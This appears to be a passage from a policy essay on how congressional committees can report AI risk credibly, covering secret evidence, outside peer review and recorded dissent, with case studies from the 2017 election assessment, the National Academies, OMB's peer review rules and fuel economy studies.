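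The companies and the agencies seem to agree, but they are not independent sources. The agencies made their assessment "in consultation with these technology companies", and the companies consulted officials on "what to disclose and when". *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the government's role to "a secret regulatory regime", which would give the companies a reason not to contradict officials. The two laboratories' separate discoveries are better corroboration, though the companies have not said whether they found the same weakness. Their spending on post-quantum encryption is also some evidence, since both brought forward their own move to it from several years away to the first half of 2027, which they would be unlikely to do for a trivial flaw.

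| Claim | Who vouches for it | What a committee could write |
|---|---|---|
| AI models found weaknesses in encryption now in use | Both companies, and agencies that received their reports | A finding that names these sources |
| The weaknesses are no immediate threat | The same companies and agencies, after consulting each other | An attributed quotation, with a note that no independent expert has confirmed it in public |
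| With more computing power, the companies could plausibly break some encryption | A press account of private talks | Nothing yet, but it should ask in a closed hearing |
| AI has broken RSA, a common encryption method | Rumours | That it found no public evidence for this |

A responsible paragraph might read: "In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use. At least one common method is very likely weaker than cryptographers had believed. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, because the companies and the agencies rely on the same findings, which we have not seen. We cannot estimate when an attacker could exploit these weaknesses." The last sentence is unsatisfying, but any date would be a guess.

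### Two reviews of the 2017 election assessment

In January 2017, U.S. intelligence agencies published a short version of a highly classified assessment of Russia's interference in the 2016 election. It kept the original's conclusions but left out most of the evidence. The most disputed judgment was that President Vladimir Putin had "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in it, and the NSA had moderate confidence.

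The Senate Intelligence Committee, chaired by Republican Richard Burr, spent 16 months reviewing the sources and analysis before announcing its first findings in July 2018. It published a full review in April 2020, with many passages blacked out. Members of both parties called the assessment coherent and well constructed, mainly because they found that the analysts they interviewed consistently denied any political pressure, that the intelligence supported the conclusions, and that the NSA's lower confidence reflected an honest difference that the agencies had disclosed.

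The Republican majority on the House Intelligence Committee had reached a partly contrary conclusion in March 2018. It accepted most of the assessment's judgments, including that Russia had interfered, but found that the judgments about Putin's strategic intentions had not followed tradecraft, the agencies' own rules for analysis. The committee adopted the report on a party-line vote, and its Democrats disputed the finding. The public version gave little of the reasoning, so outsiders had almost no basis for judging the finding except which party supported it.

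More of the reasoning came out in July 2025, when the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, declassified a longer report by the House committee's Republican staff, dated September 2020. The staff found that the only classified support for "aspired" was a fragment of one sentence, about a candidate "whose victory Putin was counting on". A CIA officer told them that five people had read it five different ways. The staff also complained that the assessment left out contrary intelligence, such as signs that Putin had held back damaging material about Hillary Clinton because he expected her to win.

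The CIA had published its own review earlier that month. Its reviewers criticised the rushed schedule, the heavy involvement of agency heads and the high confidence in the "aspired" judgment. Two senior CIA managers responsible for Russia had wanted to drop that judgment in 2016 because they thought it was weakly supported and unnecessary. But the reviewers did not dispute the credibility of the main source report and called the overall assessment defensible.

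The Senate committee's bipartisan account was at best incomplete on the Steele dossier, a set of unverified allegations about Trump. The committee had written that the assessment only summarised the dossier in an annex and did not use it in the body. The CIA's reviewers found that the body cited the annex as one of the supporting points for "aspired".

The two committees asked partly different questions. The senators mainly wanted to know whether the analysts had worked honestly and whether the whole case held together, while the House staff tested a single judgment against the rules. The House majority had the better case on that judgment, though that doesn't mean Putin was indifferent to who won. In 2018 the Senate's version was nevertheless easier to believe, because Republicans had endorsed a finding that a Republican president disliked. Their endorsement was good evidence that they were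 sincere, but it could not show whether they had missed something.

The public version of the 2017 assessment usefully disclosed that the NSA had lower confidence than other agencies in the judgment that later reviewers found weakest. This disclosure revealed no secrets. A committee relying on secret evidence should likewise publish the confidence levels for each important claim, including any differences between agencies. It should also say whether the claim rests on one source or several, unless that would help an adversary identify them.

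Declassification is not a neutral check either. Gabbard chose what to release and when, while accusing Obama administration officials of a conspiracy. Mark Warner, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, said the release endangered sensitive sources.

### AI in the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment

Each year the intelligence agencies publish an unclassified survey of threats for Congress. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) released the latest in March, based on information up to March 14. The survey's passage on AI is about a page long, names no sources, gives no confidence levels, and uses none of the standard probability terms from the agencies' own analytic rules.

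Secrecy does not fully explain these omissions. Elsewhere in the same document, the agencies cite the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on overdose deaths and an Oslo research institute on the number of wars. They also judge that China "probably" will keep seeking unification with Taiwan short of conflict. On AI, they write that China aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030 but cite no source, although the Chinese government published a plan with much the same goal in 2017. They write that armed forces have used AI to influence targeting in recent conflicts but do not name one. They advise that it is "essential" for humans to keep control of the machines but do not estimate how likely people are to lose it.

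Omissions are also hard to interpret. The 2024 edition warned that governments might use generative AI for repression abroad, and officials at that year's hearing discussed election interference. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found no meaningful mention of AI-driven disinformation or election interference in the new edition or at its hearing. The agencies may think the threat has shrunk, or the administration, which has dismantled several programmes against misinformation, may no longer want to hear about it. Readers could have distinguished between these explanations if the new edition had included a paragraph on what had changed since the previous year and why.

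At the March hearing, Gabbard described a data-extortion operation the previous August in which the attackers used an AI tool against hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. Defense One describes it as run from China. Anthropic published a very similar case in August 2025 but attributed it to a cybercriminal and did not mention China. If the two cases are the same, the agencies may have known more than Anthropic, or someone may have confused this case with another. Without a cited source, readers cannot tell which.

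An article in The National Interest (2026) praised the assessment's treatment of cyber threats but complained that it hedged on specific ongoing operations. Some vagueness about such operations is probably unavoidable, but a committee that quotes the assessment on AI should present it as the agencies' opinion, not as evidence. The foreword offers policymakers more information in a classified setting. The committee should accept and ask how likely each judgment about AI is to be true, how confident the agencies are in it, and which part of the answer the committee may print.

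### What a committee can do, and what it costs

The usual solution is to put the full argument in a classified annex, which members of Congress and cleared officials can read. A committee that already has cleared staff and a secure room needs few additional resources to produce one. But the public and most members' aides never see it. An annex can also become a place for material too weak to defend in the main text. The Steele dossier went into one as a compromise, because the FBI wanted it in the assessment and CIA officials objected. The annex therefore needs the same likelihood and confidence ratings as the published text. Classification officials should also clear the public version in writing, which they never did for Carter's 1984 paper.

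Outside readers with security clearances can help the public judge an annex. The chair and the ranking member could jointly pick three and ask each whether the published sentences follow from the secret evidence, and whether anything in that evidence contradicts them. The committee would print their signed answers, including any disagreement. In the 2017 case, asking the second question might have brought out the contrary intelligence years earlier.

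This can take months if the readers need new clearances. It also leaves some power with the government, which can refuse a clearance and review what the readers write. The pool of suitable people is small. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, with 21 experts from institutions such as MIT, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, would be an obvious place to look for people to judge the encryption findings. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) recounts how a link to a statement the group had not yet published spread online in late November and fed the rumours. To avoid this, a committee should not announce that a verdict is coming until it can publish it.

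A university laboratory or an audit firm could check company data under a confidentiality agreement. The report should state who paid the checker, which records the company refused to provide, and whether the checker reran the analysis or only read it. If the company asks to approve the final text, the committee should refuse, but it can let the company request the removal of particular trade secrets. A subpoena is the fallback. Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered their findings to the government, but companies that expect a subpoena may look less hard for problems or write less down.

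Sometimes a company can prove a result without explaining it. If a company could completely break an encryption method, outsiders could encrypt a message with a new key and see whether the company could read it. This test would not work for a weakness that makes an attack a thousand times faster but still impractical.

The simplest measure is a public list of the evidence withheld. Since a 1973 appeals court decision, *Vaughn v. Rosen*, federal agencies that refuse to release documents under the Freedom of Information Act have often had to give the court an itemised index with a reason for each refusal. A committee could use the same format. An entry might read: "Two company reports on encryption weaknesses, about 60 pages. Withheld because they would help attackers. Supports finding 3. The committee will reconsider in January 2028." Even a list can reveal sensitive information, so officials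 may ask for vaguer descriptions. Outsiders also cannot check that the list is complete.

The strictest rule would require public evidence for every finding in the summary. This would protect a report from the charge that readers have to take its main point on trust, but the report may understate a danger that only secret evidence shows. Under this rule, if the two companies had not disclosed the weaknesses in December, a committee that knew about them could not have included them in its summary.

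The rule should therefore limit secret evidence without banning it. Authors should be able to soften or drop a public finding that secret evidence contradicts, but they should not use secret evidence to strengthen a finding. If members think the secret evidence shows a much greater danger, the chair and the ranking member can say so in a short signed statement, labelled as a judgment that readers cannot check. They should do this rarely, because readers have to take each such statement on trust.

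## Having the draft reviewed from outside

Readers have to take secret evidence largely on trust, but most of an AI risk report will rest on public sources, which outside experts can check before publication. OTA, the National Academies and the executive agencies have all sent drafts to outsiders. They differ in who decides whether the authors have answered the criticism and in how much of the exchange the public sees.

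### OTA and the National Academies

Outside reviewers of OTA's drafts included the advisory panel, government agencies, independent experts and groups with a stake in the subject, according to Warner. The project team could reject any criticism, but its memo to the board gave it a reason to be careful, because a critic it had ignored could complain to a board member. OTA wrote the memo for the board, so other readers could find out who had sat on the panel but not what anyone had objected to.

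The 1984 missile defence paper skipped most of these steps. On May 25, a month after the paper came out and ten days before the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw it, OTA's director, Gibbons (1984), told the board in *TAB Review of OTA Documents* that documents on sufficiently controversial subjects needed review by an advisory panel and by the board before release. He proposed to submit any sensitive document for the board's approval, however short it was. On other short papers, he would move the notice that the board had not reviewed them from the inside pages to the front cover. These proposals were milder versions of two reforms that Warner called for in November. The plan's weakness was that it left the director to decide which subjects were sensitive.

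At the National Academies, someone other than the authors makes the final decision on whether they have answered their critics. A committee sends out its draft once all its members are satisfied with it. Reviewers get the whole draft, the statement of task and a list of criteria, and they write comments that separate major concerns from lesser ones. The committee sees the comments without the reviewers' names. It must answer every comment in what the Academies' older procedures call a "response to review", but it may reject any of them.

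One or two outside experts, known as monitors, read the revised draft, decide whether the answers to the reviewers are good enough, and can ask for more changes. When they are satisfied, the National Academies' Office of Peer Review decides whether to sign off. Once it does, only minor editorial changes are allowed. A congressional committee would need this rule more than the Academies do, because politicians are most likely to want changes at the last minute and in the summary.

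The Academies publish the reviewers' names and affiliations with the report. They keep the drafts, comments and responses permanently confidential, and ask reviewers to delete the manuscript and never to disclose their comments. Readers therefore know who reviewed the report but not what the reviewers thought of it.

### What the Peer Review Bulletin requires

OMB's first draft of the Bulletin drew 187 public comments in 2003, and a softer version drew another 57 the next year. Public Citizen's *OMB’s Second Draft of Peer Review Bulletin Creates New Problems* (2004) credited OMB with dropping its attempt at "overt political control" over the release of health and safety information, but warned that the new draft left other openings for political and industry influence. According to the Congressional Research Service, OMB added the duty to name reviewers only in the final version.

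Review has two levels. The lower level covers influential scientific information, which OMB defines as information an agency can reasonably expect to have a "clear and substantial impact" on important public policies or private decisions. The agency must have this information reviewed before release but can choose the method. Letters from a few experts are quicker, while a panel costs more but lets reviewers learn from one another. The higher level covers highly influential scientific assessments, which would include almost any serious report on AI risk.

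Some rules apply at both levels. Agencies must choose reviewers for their expertise and include a range of scientific viewpoints, which OMB distinguishes from a range of political interests. Outside reviewers are subject to conflict-of-interest rules adapted from those of the Academies. The reviewers write a report that either reproduces each person's comments or gives the group's view, including any dissent. The agency posts this report with the reviewers' names, the charge they were given and any agency response.

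For a highly influential assessment, an agency must also:

- keep its own scientists off the panel, with a rare exception that the department's Secretary or Deputy Secretary has to approve;
- avoid using the same reviewers again and again;
- give reviewers enough information to understand the data, methods and assumptions behind the main findings, which journals often don't do;
- when feasible, publish the draft for comment during the review and hold a meeting where members of the public can address the reviewers;
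- publish a written response explaining where it agrees or disagrees, what it has done or will do, and why that meets the main concerns.

OMB wants agencies to write the charge before they choose the reviewers. An agency that chose the reviewers first could fit the questions to them. The charge should ask specific technical questions, invite a broad evaluation, and ask reviewers to check that the draft identifies its uncertainties and explains how they affect the conclusions. Agencies must also post a plan for each coming review, stating roughly how many reviewers it will have, who will pick them and whether the public can comment. Critics can then object to the arrangements before anyone knows the result.

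Besides some national security information, OMB exempts from outside review decisions on individual permits, time-sensitive health and safety information, routine statistics, financial information, and routine rules on benefits and grants. An agency could plausibly use the health and safety exemption for an urgent warning that criminals were using an AI model to make a toxin. It would have trouble applying it to a general assessment that took a year to write. Analyses of the costs and benefits of regulations are also exempt, because other agencies already review them, but the data and models they rely on are not.

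The table shows what each system made public.

| | OTA | National Academies | Agency, for a highly influential assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions for reviewers | None in its published procedure | Standard criteria, published | The charge, published |
| Names | Advisory panel members | Published with the report | Published, with affiliations and credentials |
| Comments | Main criticisms, in a memo to the board | Confidential | Published, in full or as a summary |
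| Authors' answers | In the same memo | Confidential | Published |
| Who judges the answers | The director and the board | Independent monitors, then the Office of Peer Review | The agency itself |

A congressional committee could have an independent judge assess its answers to reviewers, as the Academies do, and let everyone check those answers, as an agency does. Nobody outside the Academies can check their judge's work, and an agency has no independent judge.

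### The review of the fuel economy model

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets fuel economy standards for American cars. It relies on a computer model that estimates how manufacturers could meet a proposed standard and what that would cost or save. In 2017 the Volpe Center, a research centre that is in the same department as NHTSA and had helped to build the model, arranged an outside review. A contractor, DIGITALiBiz, checked candidates for conflicts, chose four reviewers, sent them about 20 questions and collected their answers. NHTSA's *CAFE Model Peer Review* (2019) prints more than 240 pages of signed comments and staff replies, followed by the reviewers' résumés.

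Some of the replies are useful. Wallace Wade, a retired Ford engineer, objected that the model applied the same percentage weight reduction to all vehicles sharing a platform, such as the Ford Focus compact car and the Ford Escape SUV. The staff explained that a user could split the platform in the input files. Wade and another reviewer, José Mantilla, also questioned how the model chose which vehicle in each group would get new technology first. The staff replied that they had changed the method and rewritten the documentation.

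In other replies, the staff avoided the question. Walter Kreucher, a consultant, thought the model calculated fuel costs and other benefits over about 250,000 miles per vehicle, when it should have used about 150,000 to allow for vehicles that people scrap early. If he was right, the model overstated the mileage by about two-thirds. The staff answered in one sentence that the model "uses expected vehicle survival and annual mileage accumulation rates". They seem to have meant that Kreucher was wrong, but they did not say so or give a mileage figure that would settle the matter.

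Kreucher also complained that the model ignored the standards' effects on employment. The staff added parts to estimate vehicle sales, the scrapping of old cars, and jobs, and asked four more experts to review them. These reviewers noticed that when the government relaxed the standards, the model predicted cheaper new cars but fewer cars on the road in total. Howard Gruenspecht of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called this implausible. James Sallee of the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether the model treated cars as Giffen goods, rare products that people buy more of when the price rises. John Graham of Indiana University was less troubled by the difference in fleet size, though he thought the standards should not affect how much households want to travel.

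This review was valuable but came late, after NHTSA had already used the new parts to support the August 2018 proposal to relax the standards. OMB had advised agencies to get reviews before they announce their regulatory options, because afterwards an agency has committed itself and interest groups have taken positions. NHTSA published the full text of the four reviews and a digest, but the digest doesn't include staff replies beside the comments, as the 2017 review did. The agency may have answered the comments in the papers for its final rule, but a reader should not have to search for the answers.

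Résumés and signatures also help readers judge a reviewer's comments. Wade had spent decades developing engines at Ford, which gave him both knowledge and a point of view. Graham had signed the Peer Review Bulletin as a White House official, and he recommended that NHTSA consider a study he had co-authored. Academics often recommend their own work, and the advice may have been good, but readers could not have noticed the connection if his comments had been unsigned.

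### Printing the other side's letter

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) uses a simpler method for the agencies it audits. It sends the agency a draft, usually allows up to 30 days for comment, and prints the agency's letter in an appendix with its own replies. An agency that misses the deadline cannot hold up the report. This practice is a natural one for an AI risk report to copy because Congress has directed GAO to strengthen its technology assessment work since fiscal 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

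Printed comments from an organisation are good at catching factual errors in a report about it, because the organisation knows its own affairs best. They also stop it from claiming later that it wasn't consulted. But neither an audited agency nor an AI company commenting on a passage about its own model is an independent judge. OMB warns against confusing peer review with comments from stakeholders, partly because the people who know most about a subject may not send any. A committee needs both, and should print them separately so that readers don't mistake a company's letter for a scientific review.

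### Should reviewers' comments be public?

The main argument for keeping reviews confidential is that reviewers will be more candid. A young researcher may hesitate to criticise a famous one in public. In AI, reviewers may also depend on a company for a future job, grants or access to its models, and they might soften a comment that the company could read. Confidentiality also protects authors, because opponents will quote the harshest sentence of a public review even if the authors fixed the problem. Authors who expect this have a reason to pick gentle reviewers. OMB notes that the Academies recruit reviewers with strong opinions, and they can do so partly because the comments stay confidential.

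However, when review is confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the authors took the criticism seriously. The Academies ask the public to rely on their monitors, and many people do. House Republicans did not in 2026, when they demanded records from two Academies studies and did not get all of them. A congressional committee has less of a reputation to rely on than the Academies, and its members want the report to reach a particular conclusion.

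The fuel economy review is some evidence that reviewers can be frank in public. Kreucher listed "several critical flaws" under his own name, and Gruenspecht called one of the model's assumptions "extreme". But most of these reviewers were senior, and one had retired. We don't know who declined to take part, or what the eight who agreed left out.

Under OMB's compromise, agencies disclose the reviewers' names but need not reveal who made which comment. This works badly with very few reviewers, because if only one is an economist, readers will know who wrote about elasticities. It should protect most reviewers on a panel of eight or more whose fields overlap somewhat. A congressional committee should probably publish every comment in full, list the reviewers separately, and let anyone who wants to sign do so. It must explain these terms when it invites reviewers, because a promise of confidentiality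 is hard to withdraw later.

### How a review fails

**The charge is too narrow.** NHTSA told the reviewers of the new parts to judge the model but not most of its inputs, such as fuel prices. When the staff disagreed with a recommendation from the 2017 review, they often noted that it was out of scope because it concerned inputs or policy. The agency excluded the inputs because it updates them for every new rule. But the inputs largely determine the answer, so the review could not establish whether the estimated costs were right. An AI report could fail in the same way if its reviewers were asked whether testers had run a test correctly but not whether the test measured anything dangerous. Readers can check for this by looking in the charge for a question that would have exposed the summary's main claim if it were wrong.

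**The reviewers are friendly.** Some signs are that the reviewers have all worked with the authors, the same names appear in report after report, and the comments are mostly about wording. Who chose the reviewers also matters, as it did when Gibbons picked the three experts who cleared the 1984 paper. A reader should look for at least one reviewer who had publicly disagreed with the authors before the review.

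Outside review is of little use if the authors ignore the comments. In an honest reply, they accept or reject the point, give a reason, and identify any change in the text. "We appreciate this comment" does none of these. If no major comment led to a change, the draft may have been excellent, as OMB acknowledges, but the authors more likely ignored the comments.

**The review comes too late.** OTA's staff partly blamed late review for the weak policy options in its reports. A reader can check for this by comparing the date of the review with the date the chair first announced the report's conclusions.

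### A review that distrustful parties could accept

Choosing the reviewers is the hardest part when the chair and the ranking member distrust each other. If the chair chooses, the minority will dismiss the review. If each leader chooses half, the reviewers will look like two party delegations and may behave like them. If both must approve every name, either can delay the report by rejecting everyone. OMB lets agencies commission the National Academies to review a draft, and a committee could do the same. But leaders of the House Science Committee are now in open conflict with the Academies and might not accept the result.

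A better method borrows from how lawyers pick arbitrators. GAO, which serves both parties, would ask professional societies for nominations, as the Energy Department has done with the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. It would list 20 qualified people and collect their disclosure forms. The chair and the ranking member could each strike up to four names without giving reasons, but no more than two in any one field, so that neither could remove all the experts on, say, biological weapons. GAO would then choose six reviewers from the 12 or more names left. If either leader missed the deadline for striking names, the review would go ahead without their strikes.

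Each leader would then add one reviewer they expected to be hard on the draft, bringing the total to eight. The committee would publish which leader had named whom, so readers would know which two reviewers might be partisan. If GAO declined the job, a professional society or a contractor could do it, as long as both leaders signed the contract.

The leaders should agree on the charge before they see the list of names. Each could add two questions, and neither could delete the other's. The standard questions might be:

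1. For each claim in the summary, does the evidence support the stated likelihood and confidence?
2. What is the best evidence against the claim, and does the draft include it?
3. Which assumption would change the conclusions most if it were wrong?
4. Does the draft present any value judgment as a scientific finding?
5. What should we have asked you?

The last question takes little effort to add and guards against giving reviewers too narrow a charge. The committee should not ask reviewers whether Congress ought to regulate AI, because that is for the members to decide.

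Two of the reviewers should see the outline and the main evidence before anyone writes a chapter, while the plan is still easy to change. All eight should then read the full draft, including the summary, along with the evidence entries for its main claims. Every page should carry a notice that the draft is not the committee's position, as OMB requires for agency drafts that bear on a current policy decision. Drafts leak, and a photograph of any page would then include the notice. For secret evidence, the committee would use the cleared readers instead.

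While the reviewers work, the committee should send companies, agencies and advocacy groups the passages about them. They would have ten working days to reply, and the committee would print their letters with its answers.

The staff would answer every comment from the eight reviewers in a table like this one, which uses invented comments.

| Comment | Answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The draft treats success against a simulated power grid as evidence of success against a real one. | Agree. Real grids have operators who can respond. | Page 31: "likely" is now "roughly even chance". Confidence is now low. |
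| The draft ignores a 2025 study that found no benefit to novice attackers. | Agree in part. The study tested older models. | Page 33 now cites it and gives the test date. |
| The committee should recommend a licensing system. | Outside the charge. | None |
| The survey of experts is too small to use. | Disagree. The draft uses it only to show a range of opinion. | None |

GAO would also appoint a monitor, who had not reviewed the draft, to read the comments, the staff's answers and the revised text. The monitor would write a short signed statement listing any major comment that the staff had not properly answered. Elected members, not the monitor, should decide whether to publish the report, but if they publish it, they should have to include the monitor's statement.

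After the monitor has finished reviewing the draft, the committee should change the text only to correct plain errors. If a leader insists on changing a finding, the committee should print the reviewed sentence next to the new one. This rule is meant to discourage such changes, since few chairs would want to print both versions.

Staff who write a report for only one party can't use the system of strikes, because the other party has no reason to take part. They can still ask a professional society to choose the reviewers, and publish the charge to the reviewers, the comments and the staff's answers on the same day as the report. The other party will probably still call the report partisan, but it will have to explain what the reviewers missed.

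## Recording disagreement

Outside reviewers can correct a draft, but they cannot make its authors agree. When its members disagree, a committee can make a finding and print the objections to it instead of writing a sentence vague enough for everyone to sign. Committees may be tempted to be vague about AI catastrophe because experts differ so widely on it.

### Four ways to handle dissent

OTA chose panelists who disagreed, but Warner's 1984 proposal to let them publish dissenting comments suggests they had no regular way to do so.

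A member of a National Academies committee may add a dissent to its consensus study. Agencies publish critical reviews by outsiders, often with replies, but the Peer Review Bulletin doesn't require them to publish disagreements among their own scientists.

Members of congressional committees have the strongest right to dissent. Until 1970, minority views appeared with a House report only if the committee informally agreed or the whole House gave unanimous consent, according to the House's *Deschler's Precedents*. A law passed that year gave members three days to file, which the House has since cut to two. The count starts the day after a member gives notice, and one member's notice gives every member the same time to file, according to THOMAS, the Library of Congress's former legislative website.

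| Document | Right to add minority views | Time to file |
|---|---|---|
| House committee report | Yes, except in the Rules Committee | At least two days, skipping weekends and holidays unless the House is in session |
| Senate committee report | Yes, except in the Appropriations Committee | Three days |
| Print by one party's staff | None evident | None set |
| Task force report or member's own paper | None, unless its sponsors agree | None set |
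| Report by GAO or the Congressional Research Service | None, because members are not the authors | None set |

The chair of a House committee can file its end-of-Congress activity report without a committee vote if members have had a copy for at least seven days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Guide to Committee Activity Reports* (2018).

*Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* requires members to sign any separate views they file, but doesn't require anyone to sign the main report. The House's list of required contents doesn't include evidence for dissenting views or a majority response to them. The two days allowed for filing are enough to write a political statement, but not to check a year of technical work.

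### The fuel economy study of 2001

After the 1973 oil crisis, Congress required each carmaker's fleet to meet a minimum average fuel economy. Starting in fiscal year 1996, it barred the Transportation Department from changing these Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards, or even studying them. It then asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the standards' effects and report by July 1, 2001.

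The National Research Council, the Academies' operating arm, called the result "a very short, very intense study". The committee's 13 unpaid members first met in early February and released an unedited version in July. Their chairman, the economist Paul Portney, presented it to senators on August 2. The U.S. Senate's *Report of the National Academy of Sciences on the Effectiveness and Impact* (2002) is the printed record of that hearing.

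Eleven members concluded that the shift to smaller, lighter cars in the late 1970s and early 1980s had probably caused between 1,300 and 2,600 extra traffic deaths in 1993. They blamed the fuel-economy standards for only some of this shift, because high petrol prices and carmakers' efforts to cut costs had also contributed. Traffic deaths had fallen over the period, but the majority thought they would have fallen further without the shift.

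David Greene, a researcher at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Maryann Keller, a car industry analyst, disagreed. The National Academies printed their eight-page dissent as an appendix. The committee's executive summary attributed the estimate to "all but two members". A footnote named the two, gave their view and said they disputed only the safety finding. A senator who read only the summary would have known about the disagreement.

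### Two readings of the same study

Both sides relied heavily on a 1997 study by Charles Kahane of NHTSA, which estimated how traffic deaths would change if vehicles were 100 pounds lighter. Adrian Lund, a committee member who ran the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, defended the majority's finding at the hearing. He told senators that every study of the question had found more injuries in smaller cars, and that deaths had fallen for other reasons, such as seat belts and less drunk driving.

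Greene and Keller accepted that the people in the lighter car fare worse in a collision. In a head-on crash, the sudden changes in the two cars' speeds depend on the ratio of their masses:

Δv₁ / Δv₂ = m₂ / m₁

The risk of death in a crash rises with roughly the fourth power of the change in speed. If two cars collide and one weighs twice as much as the other, people in the lighter car are therefore about 16 times (2⁴) as likely to die. But if both cars become 10 percent lighter, the weight ratio and the changes in speed stay the same. Greene and Keller concluded that differences in weight between vehicles were dangerous, but that a lighter fleet was not necessarily more dangerous.

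The dissenters then used Kahane's estimates to work out what would happen if every car and light truck became 10 percent lighter. Crashes with other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists would cause 16 more deaths a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But single-vehicle crashes, such as rollovers and crashes into trees, would cause 830 more. The total of 846, give or take 147, was clearly above zero, so the dissenters needed a reason to doubt the single-vehicle figure.

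Greene and Keller cited NHTSA's frontal crash tests of 2001 cars, which showed no relationship between weight and safety ratings, and its measurements of rollover stability, which showed none among cars or among trucks. They suspected that Kahane's results reflected differences between drivers. Younger people tend to drive smaller cars, for example, and researchers have poor data on who drives which car, and where. Greene and Keller acknowledged that laboratory tests might miss something about real crashes, and estimated that heavier cars' ability to knock down trees and poles could account for about 100 of the deaths.

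The two sides also disagreed about whether Kahane had dealt with earlier criticism. In 1996 a panel of eight experts reviewed a draft of the study and was "unable to endorse the quantitative conclusions". Greene told the senators that the panel thought the defects could not be corrected. Lund later said that after the review Kahane had done what the panel asked, by testing his assumptions and stating the statistical uncertainty.

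At the hearing, Greene put his weakest argument first, telling senators that fuel economy and traffic deaths since the 1960s were "about as uncorrelated as they could possibly be". He and Keller had been more careful in the appendix. They asked whether such national trends could teach anything, answered "Probably not", and used them only to show that no clear relationship was visible.

The dissenters had a good case that the range of 1,300 to 2,600 was too precise. Their case that the true number might be zero was weaker, since the best available study suggested otherwise. A reader can reach this judgment because both sides identified the study they relied on and the part of it they disputed.

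### The leak and the corrections

On July 17, 2001, about two weeks before the hearing, *The New York Times* reported on a leaked draft of the executive summary. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Leaked Study on CAFE* noted that a House committee had begun work on the standards that same week. The institute, an advocacy group that opposes the standards, had not seen the draft, but it used the article to argue that the Academies had admitted the programme was deadly, and that a 1992 Academies study had missed those deaths, so nobody should trust the new committee's assurances about the future.

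According to Senator John Kerry, the draft gave carmakers 6 to 10 years to make large improvements, and the final report gave them 15. The committee also deleted a sentence saying that carmakers could make significant gains with "minimal or no weight reduction" and therefore little danger. Senator Dianne Feinstein asked whether anyone had telephoned about the draft. Portney said that carmakers, environmental advocates and academics had all called him, but only for information.

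Portney explained the changes by saying that the members had written separate parts in a hurry and first met to discuss the whole draft, with comments from nine outside reviewers, on the day of the leak. This is believable, and another member said that nobody had disputed the new timing. But when Feinstein asked about the deleted sentence, Portney replied that he "can't for the life of me tell you". A colleague then explained that carmakers could avoid cutting weight but might cut it anyway. If the committee had kept a dated list of changes to its summary, with reasons, Portney could have explained the deletion.

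In August, carmakers told the Academies that some of the committee's estimated fuel savings were physically impossible because it had counted the same saving more than once. The committee held a public meeting on October 5, where industry representatives and analysts with other views gave presentations. It published its answer in the National Research Council's *Technology and Economic Analysis in the Prepublication Version of the Report*. The committee corrected several minor calculation and data entry errors, which slightly lowered its average estimates, and removed the upper and lower bounds because readers had misunderstood them. It also ran a more detailed simulation for one type of vehicle, the mid-size SUV, and its most optimistic original estimate was less than 10 percent above an aggressive development target. The committee left its main findings essentially unchanged.

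The committee was judging its own work, though it first heard its critics in public. It reopened only the technology estimates and their economic consequences, because the carmakers had challenged them. It did not revisit the number of deaths, even though two of its members had disputed that number in print.

### How others used the dissent

At the Senate hearing, the dissent got attention largely because Portney brought Greene with him and mentioned the disagreement in his written statement. Senator Jeff Bingaman asked Greene to explain it. Senator Conrad Burns, who was wary of stricter standards, cited the 1,300 to 2,600 deaths in his statement without mentioning that two members disagreed. Kerry, who wanted stricter standards, relied on a point the whole committee accepted, that carmakers could save fuel with better technology without making vehicles smaller.

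Charles Lave, another committee member, left the dissent out of *A New CAFE*, his account that autumn. He promoted one of the committee's ideas, a fuel economy target that would depend on weight for lighter vehicles and stay fixed above 4,000 pounds. It would encourage carmakers to make their heaviest vehicles lighter, reducing differences in weight. Both sides in the safety dispute thought that reducing those differences would save lives, so Congress could have considered the idea without first deciding which side was right about 1993.

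In January 2002 the Competitive Enterprise Institute held a discussion of the report. In *Does CAFE Kill?*, Evans (2002), a leading researcher on vehicle size and safety whose work the dissenters had cited, called Greene "an environmental zealot" and Keller "an automotive journalist". He also made a serious argument from five sets of data, in which drivers in crashes between two light cars faced about twice the risk of those in crashes between two heavy ones. He attributed this to size, because bigger cars have more material to absorb a crash.

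Evans was closer to the dissenters here than he acknowledged. They had noted that Kahane could not separate weight from size, and that carmakers could use lighter materials without shrinking a car. The useful question for Congress was whether carmakers would save fuel with lighter materials or with smaller cars. Evans instead ended by saying that stricter standards "will kill even more", which does not follow if carmakers use the technology that the committee described.

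### A dissent that disputes no estimate

In 1992 the National Academies published *Responsible Science*, a report on misconduct in research. Two of its authors, the biologists Howard Schachman and Keith Yamamoto, refused to support it. In their *Minority Statement* (1992), which takes up little more than a page, they objected that the report's tone was unfair to scientists, that its definition of misconduct was unclear, and that it said too little about how universities should handle accusations and conflicts of interest.

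Schachman and Yamamoto's second objection was that a category called "other misconduct" blurred the line between fraud, which needs government oversight, and sloppy work, which does not. A legislator could act on that by changing the definition. But readers can't do much with a complaint about tone, and the statement cites no evidence that could settle it. An AI author who calls a report "alarmist" or "complacent" should have to identify the sentence and say how it should read.

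### Dang's argument for minority reports

When scientists can't agree, they often publish only the majority's view. In *Minority Reports*, the philosopher of science Haixin Dang (2023) argues that they should publish a minority report as well, because a forced consensus tends towards whatever everyone can accept and may leave out important evidence. One of her examples is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which could not agree on how much melting polar ice would add to sea levels and so left that contribution out of the projections in its fourth assessment. Sea levels then rose much more than projected.

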